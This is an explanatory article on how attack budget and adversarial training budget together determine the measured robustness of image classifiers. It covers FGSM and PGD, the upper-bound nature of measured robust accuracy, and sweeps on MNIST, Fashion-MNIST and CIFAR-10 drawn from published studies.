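# How attack strength and adversarial training strength together determine measured robustness

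## What do attack strength and training strength mean, and what does a robustness test measure?

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns a label. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier returns the wrong label, often with changes too small for a person to notice. In adversarial training, a common defence, the developer generates altered pictures throughout training and trains the model to label them correctly. In a robustness test, the tester attacks the finished model and measures the percentage of test pictures it still labels correctly. That percentage depends on the developer's choices during training and the tester's choices afterwards, and either set of choices can change it by tens of percentage points.

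Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why tiny changes to the inputs are enough to change a model's output. Suppose the model computes $w^\top x$ from $n$ inputs. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Each input moves by only $\epsilon$, but the total shift grows with $n$, and even a small picture has thousands of inputs. They also tested GoogLeNet, a network that labels photographs. Changing each value in an image by .007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label.

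### Threat models, norms and budgets

A test result is hard to interpret unless the tester states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this statement the threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack). *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four levels of attacker knowledge: the target model's weights (white-box), training data for building a substitute model (transfer), the target's output probabilities, or only its predicted label. At the last two levels, the attacker has to search for an adversarial input by querying the target.

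Capability comes down to the attack budget, $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$, which is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, together with a norm, which is a rule for measuring size. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to a picture's values, the two usual norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 steps. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If the attacker changes all of them by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74. An attacker with an $\ell_2$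 budget of 1.74 could instead turn one black pixel white and leave the rest alone, so the size of a budget means little unless the norm is also given.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They knew of no published reason for these values.

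### The training objective and the two basic attacks

In the notation of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, adversarial training tries to solve a problem with one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{train}}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

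The inner maximization is an attack that searches for the perturbation within the training budget $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ that makes the loss $\ell$ as large as possible. The loss is large when the model $f_\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The outer minimization is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for most networks, so developers use an approximate search.

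The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value rises. The formula moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, which would be the worst perturbation if the loss were a linear function of the picture. It is also the exact worst perturbation for logistic regression. In a deep network, the loss curves as the picture changes, so one full-size step can land where the loss is no longer high.

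Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d}\big(\delta^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^t),y))\big).$$

The search usually starts from a random $\delta^0$ inside the budget, and the step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$. The projection $\Pi$ returns the perturbation to the allowed set. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it does this by clipping each coordinate to the interval from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. Restarting PGD means running it again from another random point and keeping the best result.

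### What makes an attack strong, and what makes training strong

The budget sets the region that the attacker may search. How well the attacker searches it depends on the number of steps, the step size, the restarts, the loss and, for query attacks, the number of queries. Dong and colleagues use "attack strength" to mean only the number of iterations or queries, and they plot accuracy against these separately from the budget. Even under a wider definition that includes the budget, it is useful to separate the two, because a bigger budget can create new errors, while a better search only finds errors that already exist within the budget.

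The settings also interact. Ten steps of 2/255 can change a colour value by at most 20/255, which is more than enough for a budget of 8/255. If the tester raises the budget to 32/255 without changing the step size or the number of steps, a search that starts from the original picture cannot reach the edge of the allowed region.

The loss that an attack maximises can noticeably affect its strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran several versions of PGD on 43 models. The version that most often did best left an average accuracy of 54.84% when it maximised cross-entropy, the usual training loss. With the same budget and number of iterations, it left 50.42% when it maximised the highest wrong label's score minus the right label's score.

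Croce and Hein also warn against judging an attack by its iteration count, since in their runs the loss flattened after a few iterations for most step sizes. Carlini and colleagues offer a more useful check, which is to double the iterations and see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the first run had not converged.

Training strength has the same ingredients (budget, steps, step size) plus the mix of clean and perturbed pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the loss

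$$\tilde J = 0.5\,J(\theta,x,y)+0.5\,J\big(\theta,\,x+\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\,y\big),$$

half on the clean picture and half on its FGSM version, whereas the nested objective above has no clean term at all. Their MNIST experiments show how little the training budget means by itself. Under an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.25, a network without adversarial training mislabelled 89.4% of the digits, and with adversarial training the figure fell to 17.9%. As a control they trained on random noise limited to the same size per pixel. The error rate stayed at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for the other. The noise filled the same budget, but it hardly ever pointed in a harmful direction.

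The 17.9% is also somewhat suspect, because the test used the same attack as training. Carlini and colleagues warn that this is likely to overestimate robustness.

### True and measured robust accuracy

For each test picture $x_i$, let $r_i$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it, with $r_i=0$ if the model already gets the clean picture wrong. True robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of pictures that need more than $\epsilon$:

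$$A(\epsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1[\,r_i>\epsilon\,].$$

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition. The graph of $A$ against $\epsilon$ is the robustness curve, which *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed using in place of scores at a single budget.

A tester rarely knows $r_i$. What the tester has is an attack that returns a candidate perturbation for each picture. If the candidate fools the model, the matter is settled, since anyone can feed the altered picture to the model and check. If it doesn't, nothing is settled: perhaps no fooling perturbation exists within the budget, or perhaps the search missed it. Every error that an attack finds is a true error, but some true errors may go unfound, so measured robust accuracy $\hat A(\epsilon)$ is always an upper bound:

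$$\hat A(\epsilon)\ge A(\epsilon).$$

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) applies the same caveat to its own scores from AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard suite of three gradient attacks and one query attack. When two attacks with the same budget give different accuracies for the same model on the same pictures, the lower one is therefore closer to the model's true robustness. Counting a picture as robust only if every attack fails on it, as AutoAttack does, gives a still better estimate.

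*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack achieves. This gap can be large. At a CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, a defence called PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation but less than 10% under a stronger search. An adversarially trained model started at 47% and changed little, so the stronger search reversed the ranking of the two models.

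The true value can be computed for small networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the network as a set of linear constraints, with an on/off variable for each unit whose state the perturbation could change. A solver then either finds a perturbation that causes a misclassification or proves that none exists. The table gives their results for one MNIST architecture, converted from error to accuracy. Each row is a separate network, trained for that row's budget by minimising a provable bound on the worst-case loss.

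| Budget ($\ell_\infty$, pixels from 0 to 1) | Accuracy after PGD | True robust accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

At the largest budget, PGD missed about a fifth of all the errors. The training and attack budgets rise together in the table, so it cannot show which one made the search harder. It does show that the measurement error varies considerably. The exact computation took around ten hours for a full test set, on networks far smaller than those used in practice.

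*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example of an attack missing a perturbation that exists. At a budget of 0.1, 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts failed to make a robust network misclassify a handwritten eight. An exact solver found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify it as a two. The region of successful perturbations was in a corner of the allowed set, and the gradients did not lead there.

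If the gap between measured and true accuracy varies between models, it can also hide an improvement. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) compares ways of computing gradients for networks whose weights take only two values, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Switching from one method to another raised true accuracy from 14.70% to 20.08%, but accuracy measured with PGD fell from 24.98% to 24.69%. Each PGD test used the same gradient method as the training run, so changing the method also changed the attack.

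### Why true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget

A tester without an exact solver can still catch some failed attacks, because the true curve must have a certain shape for every model. Fix a classifier, a norm, a picture $x$ and two budgets $\epsilon_1<\epsilon_2$. Let $S(\epsilon)$ be the set of perturbations $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ for which $x+\delta$ is a valid picture.

1. Any perturbation of size at most $\epsilon_1$ also has size at most $\epsilon_2$, so $S(\epsilon_1)\subseteq S(\epsilon_2)$.
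2. If nothing in $S(\epsilon_2)$ fools the classifier on $x$, then nothing in $S(\epsilon_1)$ does either.
3. So every picture that is robust at $\epsilon_2$ is robust at $\epsilon_1$, and counting the pictures gives $A(\epsilon_2)\le A(\epsilon_1)$.

This argument holds for a model trained at any budget by any method, so training cannot make the true curve rise. It requires the same test pictures at both attack budgets and a classifier that always gives the same answer for the same input.

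If a measured curve rises, with $\hat A(\epsilon_2)>\hat A(\epsilon_1)$, then the attack fooled the model on some picture at $\epsilon_1$ but failed on the same picture at $\epsilon_2$. The perturbation from the first run is still allowed in the second, so the second run missed an error that the tester had already found.

Carlini and colleagues use this as a sanity test and conclude that an attack is likely flawed if its success rate falls as the budget grows. Their checklist requires success to increase "strictly", which is slightly stronger than what the proof establishes, because the true success rate stays the same between two budgets if no picture has its $r_i$ between them. They also note that at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 the attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

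### An example with five pictures

In this example, five test pictures have smallest fooling perturbations of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 20, in units of 1/255. The model misclassifies the first picture without any perturbation, so true accuracy starts at 80%. It drops by 20 percentage points when the budget reaches 2, and again at 5, 9 and 20. The table compares this true curve with the results of two imperfect attacks. Attack A finds every error except the one on the third picture at a budget of 16. Attack B fails on the third picture at every budget.

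| Budget (/255) | True accuracy | Measured, attack A | Measured, attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 8 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 16 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Attack A's curve rises from 20% to 40% between budgets 12 and 16, although the model is the same and the third picture is still only 5/255 away from an error. The rise comes from the attack missing errors within its budget, not from greater robustness. FGSM can fail in this way because it tries only one point, at the far end of a single direction. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that one-step training can produce networks that a small FGSM step fools but a full-size step does not.

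Whether a tester notices that an attack has failed depends on the budgets tested. A tester who ran attack A only at 4, 8 and 16 would report 60%, 40% and 40%, a flat stretch that the true curve could easily have had. Attack B's failure is harder to notice because its curve never rises, even though it is 20 points too high from a budget of 8 onwards. A rising curve proves that an attack failed, but an attack can also fail while its curve falls. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD mostly missed pictures whose smallest fooling perturbation was close to the budget. An attack that finds each error only at a slightly larger budget than necessary shifts the whole curve to the right, but the curve still falls.

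The tester can easily remove the rise by carrying every successful perturbation forward to the larger budgets. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), an audit of small quantum-attention models, does this with the loss, whose true maximum likewise cannot fall as the budget grows. In 5 of its 40 distinct checks, independent PGD runs reached a lower loss at some larger budget than at a smaller one. The audit reports the carried-forward values but also keeps the independent runs on record so that these failures stay visible. Minimum-norm attacks, which look for $r_i$ directly, avoid the problem because they give each picture a single distance, and the picture is no longer counted as robust at any budget beyond it. For attack A, carrying the perturbation from budget 12 forward to 16 restores the correct 20%, but attack B has no such perturbation to carry forward.

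## What happens when the attack budget differs from the training budget?

A developer has to fix $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ before anyone attacks the model. The tester then picks an $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$, and a real attacker can ignore both numbers. The usual budgets are mostly conventions, so there is little reason to expect the model to face the same budget it was trained with. If the budgets differ, the developer has trained either too weakly or too strongly, and one of these mistakes can be much worse than the other. An artificial problem small enough to solve exactly is a useful place to start.

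### A linear classifier with an exact answer

Consider an example with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. An input $x$ is a list of numbers, called features. In class $y$ the features have means $y\mu$, and each has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, so it is correct when $y\,(w\cdot x)$ is positive.

As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker does the most damage by moving every feature by the full $\epsilon$ in its harmful direction. This lowers $y\,(w\cdot x)$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker doesn't need to search for anything, so measured and true robust accuracy are the same here. Before the attack, $y\,(w\cdot x)$ follows a normal distribution with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. The classifier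 stays correct if this quantity exceeds $\epsilon_{\text{test}}\|w\|_1$, which gives

$$A(\epsilon_{\text{test}})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\epsilon_{\text{test}}\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

Ideal training at budget $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ picks the weights that make this expression largest with $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ in place of $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$. Three steps find them:

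1. Each weight should have the same sign as its feature's mean, because the opposite sign lowers $w\cdot\mu$ and leaves both norms unchanged. The numerator is then $\sum_j |w_j|\,(|\mu_j|-\epsilon_{\text{train}})$.
2. A feature with $|\mu_j|\le\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ can't add anything to that sum, so its weight should be zero.
3. For the remaining features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes the ratio largest when the weights are proportional to $|\mu_j|-\epsilon_{\text{train}}$.

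The result is

$$w_j=\operatorname{sign}(\mu_j)\,\max(|\mu_j|-\epsilon_{\text{train}},\,0).$$

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves that these weights are the best a linear classifier can have, even when one class is more common than the other. It also shows that minimising any strictly decreasing loss under attack leads to the same weights if the classifier has no bias term. Adversarial training with the usual logistic loss would therefore find them, given unlimited data.

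*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) shows that the best robust classifier is the same as the best ordinary classifier for a problem whose class means are closer together. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can turn a mean of 1 into 0.8 and a mean of 0.3 into 0.1. If the budget is at least as large as a feature's mean, the attacker can erase the difference between the classes on that feature, so the best robust classifier ignores that feature.

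Let $\mu=(1,\,0.3,\,0.3,\,0.3,\,0.3)$ and $\sigma=0.5$, which gives one strong feature and four weak ones. Training at budget 0 gives $w=\mu$, with $w\cdot\mu=1.36$, $\|w\|_1=2.2$ and $\|w\|_2\approx1.166$. Against an attack budget of 0.5, the accuracy is $\Phi\big((1.36-1.1)/0.583\big)=\Phi(0.446)$, or 67.2%. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Training budget | Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at $\epsilon_{\text{test}}=0.2$ | Accuracy at $\epsilon_{\text{test}}=0.5$ |
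|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 99.0% | 94.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.7% | 95.0% | 78.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 97.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% |

In each column, the classifier trained at that column's budget has the highest accuracy, as follows from the derivation. The losses from a mismatch are uneven, though. Training at 0.2 and then facing an attack at 0.5 gives 78.1% accuracy instead of 84.1%, a loss of six points, while training at 0.5 and facing one at 0.2 loses only half a point.

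The weak features explain the difference. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can push a feature whose mean is 0.3 past zero, so that on average it points to the wrong class. A classifier that still puts weight on such features does worse than one that ignores them. With a budget of 0.2, the weak features still provide some evidence for the correct class, but the strong feature provides most of it, so ignoring the weak ones lowers accuracy only slightly.

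Training too strongly can still be worse than training too weakly. Any training budget from 0.3 to just below 1 produces the same classifier, which uses only the strong feature. At a budget of 1, the formula sets every weight to zero, so the classifier does no better than chance. It would score 50% against an attack budget of 0.2, 45 points below the best available classifier.

The norm matters too. An $\ell_2$ attacker lowers $y\,(w\cdot x)$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, so the expression inside $\Phi$ becomes

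$$\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|_2}-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}.$$

The weights now appear only in the first term, which does not contain the budget. The choice $w=\mu$ is therefore best at every attack budget, and the developer loses nothing by training at a different budget from the attacker's. Dobriban and colleagues show that this result holds only when the classes are equally common. If one class is more common, the best boundary moves as the budget grows, and no single classifier is best both with and without an attack.

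These results assume unlimited training data. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, study a similar problem in which the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of weights. In that setting, clean accuracy can fall, rise and fall again as the training budget grows, and matching the training budget to the attack budget is no longer guaranteed to be best.

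### The same comparison on a neural network

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports a similar comparison on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Durgule trained one network on clean pictures only and two against 20-step PGD, one with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2, then attacked all three at both budgets.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at $\epsilon_{\text{test}}=0.1$ | Accuracy at $\epsilon_{\text{test}}=0.2$ |
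|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The test attack also took 20 PGD steps, with three random starts per image. Its step size was a quarter of the budget, so step size limited the search no more at 0.2 than at 0.1.

Durgule concludes that robustness does not transfer across budgets, but the table supports this only when the attack is stronger than the training budget. The network trained at 0.1 is almost useless at 0.2, where it scores 60 points lower than the network trained for that budget. The network trained at 0.2 still does well at 0.1, though the stronger training lowered its clean accuracy by 1.59 points.

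Some of this asymmetry follows from logic. A network's true accuracy cannot rise as the attack budget grows, so its true accuracy at the training budget is a lower bound on its accuracy at every smaller budget. It sets no lower bound for larger budgets, since a network could classify every picture correctly at 0.1 and every picture incorrectly at 0.2. A developer who trains with too large a budget risks a low bound or a failed training run, but weaker attacks cannot push the network's true accuracy below that bound.

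The network trained at 0.2 even beats the one trained at 0.1 when both are attacked at 0.1, by 2.28 points. The Gaussian calculation rules that out for an ideal linear classifier, but a real network learns from limited data with an imperfect optimiser, so training at the attack budget need not give the best score. Durgule repeated the experiments with three random seeds but gives a single figure for each network, and retraining might well change the scores by 2.28 points, though it is unlikely to explain a gap of 60.

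The experiment is also limited to one dataset and one small network, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Half of the training loss came from clean pictures, and Durgule kept the version of each network with the best clean validation accuracy. Both choices favour clean accuracy over robustness, so training on perturbed pictures alone could produce a differently shaped curve.

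The collapse looks repeatable. In *Blind Adversarial Training*, Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020) trained LeNet-5, another small network, on the same dataset with PGD at 0.1. It scored 85.7% on clean pictures, 81.7% at an attack budget of 0.05, 74.6% at 0.1 and 7.5% at 0.2. The last two figures are within two points of Durgule's. Like Durgule's, their training loss gave clean and perturbed pictures equal weight, so the agreement doesn't settle whether that mix matters.

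### The robustness cliff

In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) describe a common worry about adversarial training, which is that accuracy may drop sharply when the attacker's budget is slightly larger than the training budget. They call such a drop a "robustness cliff".

The drop in accuracy between two attack budgets is the share of pictures whose smallest fooling perturbation $r_i$ lies between them. Judging by Durgule's attack, $r_i$ was between 0.1 and 0.2 for 64.6% of the test pictures on the network trained at 0.1, but for only 7% on the network trained at 0.2.

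The training objective allows such bunching. The inner attack searches only perturbations up to $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$. If that budget is 0.1, two networks that behave identically up to 0.1 receive the same loss, even if one fails at 0.11 and the other stays correct up to 0.3. Training may still push errors well past the budget, but only as a side effect.

Accuracy also falls more steeply when there are many inputs, as the linear example can show. If we keep the strong feature and raise the number of weak ones from 4 to 100, still with means of 0.3, the classifier trained at 0.2 has $w\cdot\mu=3.8$, $\|w\|_1=10.8$ and $\|w\|_2\approx1.281$. The table compares its accuracy with that of the classifier trained at 0.5, which ignores the weak features however many there are.

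| Attack budget | Trained at 0.2 | Trained at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| 0.3 | 80.9% | 91.9% |
| 0.4 | 20.8% | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 84.1% |

At an attack budget of 0.5, the classifier trained at 0.2 has 78.1% accuracy with four weak features but almost none with a hundred. Together, the hundred features make it very accurate without an attack, but as features are added, the attacker's total shift grows faster than the random noise, which partly cancels out. The smallest attack that causes an error is therefore similar for most inputs, falling between 0.29 and 0.41 for about two-thirds of them. This is an analogy for the image results rather than an explanation, because deep networks aren't linear. Image classifiers do also take many inputs, though, with 784 pixels even in a Fashion-MNIST picture.

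The sharp drop in accuracy is easier to see on some datasets than on others. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) plots accuracy against the attack budget for two networks trained with PGD, one on MNIST at 0.3 and one on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both networks were at least as accurate at smaller attack budgets as at their training budget. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack budget passed 0.3.

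The networks' accuracy at their training budgets suggests why the CIFAR-10 curve drops less sharply beyond that point. The MNIST network fell from 98.8% on clean digits to 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack at 0.3, so it still had nearly all of its accuracy to lose at larger budgets. The CIFAR-10 network fell from 87.3% to 45.8% at 8/255, so it had already lost almost half of its correct answers before the attack exceeded the training budget.

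Xie and colleagues give figures for a similar MNIST network, also trained with PGD at 0.3. Under a PGD attack, its accuracy was 98.0% at a budget of 0.1, 96.6% at 0.2 and 93.8% at 0.3. They also tested budgets up to 0.5 with a transfer attack, using images that PGD had generated against an undefended network. Accuracy was 97.8% at 0.3 and 20.2% at 0.5. No training could have prevented all of that fall, because no classifier can do better than guessing at a budget of 0.5. The collapse of the Fashion-MNIST network trained at 0.1 was avoidable, however, since another network with the same architecture kept 68.24% accuracy at 0.2.

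Measurement error can also make a drop in accuracy look steeper than it is. Durgule's 72.98% at 0.1 is an upper bound, so part of the drop may have happened earlier than the table suggests. The 8.35% at 0.2 is also an upper bound, so accuracy has certainly collapsed by that point.

Testing at the training budget reveals little of this. At an attack budget of 0.1, Durgule's two adversarially trained networks differed in accuracy by about two points, so they would have looked nearly equal to someone who tested only at that budget. Durgule also recorded the loss during that attack on 3,000 pictures that each network had classified correctly, and the average final losses differed by only 0.052.

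### Training at a larger budget, or at many budgets

One precaution is to train at a larger budget than the attacker is likely to have. This worked well on Fashion-MNIST, but there are limits to how much a developer can increase the training budget.

*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes attempts to retrain the Madry MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, with 40 PGD steps each time. Training failed at every budget above 0.3. The paper attributes the failures to the visible distortion of the digits. This explanation is convincing at budgets of 0.5 and above but less so at 0.4, where one of Tjeng and colleagues' networks had a true accuracy of 51%. Robust classification was evidently possible at that budget, but PGD training failed to achieve it.

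Madry and colleagues saw a failure similar to that of the linear classifier whose weights all went to zero. Networks that were too small gave the same answer for every picture after PGD training, although they could learn an accurate classifier from clean data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) addresses failed training at large budgets by changing the starting weights.

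On CIFAR-10, training at larger budgets can succeed, but it greatly reduces clean accuracy. *SORA* (2026) introduces a form of adversarial training that takes little compute and adjusts its own step size. Its clean accuracy was 87.85% when the training budget was 4/255, 79.90% at 8/255, 72.18% at 12/255 and 67.66% at 16/255. Accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the network trained at 16/255 stays below 68% however weak the attack is. Training with a safety margin can therefore lower accuracy by about 20 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.59 points on Fashion-MNIST.

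Varying the budget during training is a possible compromise. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that a fixed training budget made them robust only at that value. They recommend drawing a new budget at random for each training picture. Their best results came from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 8/255, cut off at 16/255, ignoring the sign of each draw. This gives half of the pictures a budget below about 5/255, and a little over a quarter a budget above 8/255.

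Kurakin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with one-step attacks, which normally move every colour value by the full budget. If that budget is fixed, the network trains only on clean images and images perturbed by the full budget, so smaller perturbations can also fool it. PGD can stop anywhere inside the allowed region, so a network trained with it has trained on some smaller perturbations. Randomly varying the budget adds intermediate sizes to one-step training, but it did not make these networks resistant to attacks with many steps.

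Wong and colleagues tried to prevent the sharp drop in accuracy beyond the training budget by letting the budget grow separately for each picture. They measured perturbations by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much brightness moves between pixels and how far it moves. For each MNIST picture, the training attack began with a budget of 0.1 and multiplied it by 1.4 after every five steps. It stopped as soon as it fooled the network, or after 50 steps, by which time the budget had reached about 2.1. On CIFAR-10, the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.38 in the same way.

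Pictures closer to an error thus contribute smaller perturbations. The developer doesn't have to choose a single budget, and the network trains less on perturbations too large for any classifier to handle. The CIFAR-10 network kept 76% accuracy at a Wasserstein budget of 0.1, compared with 3% for an ordinary network. However, Wong and colleagues did not compare it with a network trained at a fixed budget, so their results cannot show that the growing budget made the drop in accuracy less steep.

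Xie and colleagues made such a comparison but fitted the budget to each picture differently. They used DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack that moves each picture just past the network's decision boundary. Their method shortens any perturbation longer than the current average, then scales all of them down by a tenth, so many pictures end up just short of the boundary. The table shows accuracies under PGD on Fashion-MNIST, along with those of a network trained on unmodified DeepFool perturbations.

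| Attack budget | Fixed training budget of 0.1 | Shortened DeepFool perturbations | Unmodified DeepFool perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.7% | 88.8% | 87.5% |
| 0.05 | 81.7% | 79.4% | 72.9% |
| 0.1 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 49.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 11.3% |

The accuracy of the two adaptive methods falls less steeply between attack budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, but mainly because it has already dropped by the time the budget reaches 0.1. The methods are at some disadvantage because DeepFool measures size in the $\ell_2$ norm and the test used $\ell_\infty$. Even so, neither exceeds 11.3% at 0.2, while Durgule's network, trained at a fixed budget of 0.2, kept 68.24%. For a developer worried about an attacker with a budget of 0.2, these results favour training at a fixed budget of 0.2.

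## Which training budget gives the best accuracy at a given attack budget?

For the ideal linear classifier in the Gaussian example, the best training budget equals the attack budget. Neural networks follow this rule only loosely. With the attack budget fixed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, different experiments have found the best training budget to be half that value, slightly above it, or well above it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the training methods, and some of it from how hard the testers attacked.

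### A sweep that favoured half the attack budget

In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 (in units of 1/255) and attacked them all at 8. Training at 4 worked best, averaging 57.6% accuracy against 200 PGD steps over three training runs, compared with 51.7% for training at 8. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 93.0% compared with 90.8%. Training at 4 also beat training at 8 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

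The method is unusual, though. Its training attack takes a single step from a random start, towards the wrong class that currently has the highest probability. The method also softens the labels by spreading part of the correct class's probability over the wrong classes. These soft labels account for much of the result. At a training budget of 8, they raised accuracy against 20-step PGD from 43.4% to 55.3%.

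Some evidence suggests that the accuracies are too high. When Wang and Zhang changed the attack's loss from cross-entropy to the margin between the highest wrong score and the right one, the accuracy of the network trained with a budget of 4 fell from 60.1% to 58.0% under a 100-step attack. The same change did not lower accuracy for an ordinary PGD-trained network. If the result depends on the loss, at least one of the attacks is missing errors. These networks were also never tested with AutoAttack, which appeared two years later.

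The low score for training at 12 is also hard to interpret because that network was probably not trained against a strong attack. Wang and Zhang report that one-step training attacks stop working properly at budgets of 12 or 16. In their sweep, training at 4 beat training at 8 for this method under these attacks, but that isn't good evidence that developers in general should train at half the attack budget.

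### Sweeps of standard PGD training

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) found a different pattern with standard PGD training. They raised the training budget by 10% and 20% and kept the attack budget at 8/255. They measured robustness with a combination of AutoAttack and another gradient attack that targets particular wrong classes.

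| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 with extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 58.72% |
| 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 58.77% |

Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 9.6/255 increases accuracy by one point, about four times the spread of 0.23 points that Gowal and colleagues report for training at 8/255. With half a million extra images, the gain shrinks to 0.36 points, not much more than the spread of 0.25 points in that setting. Accuracy was still rising at the largest budget, so the best budget may be larger than any tested. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a similar benefit for a mostly one-step method, again only within a certain range.

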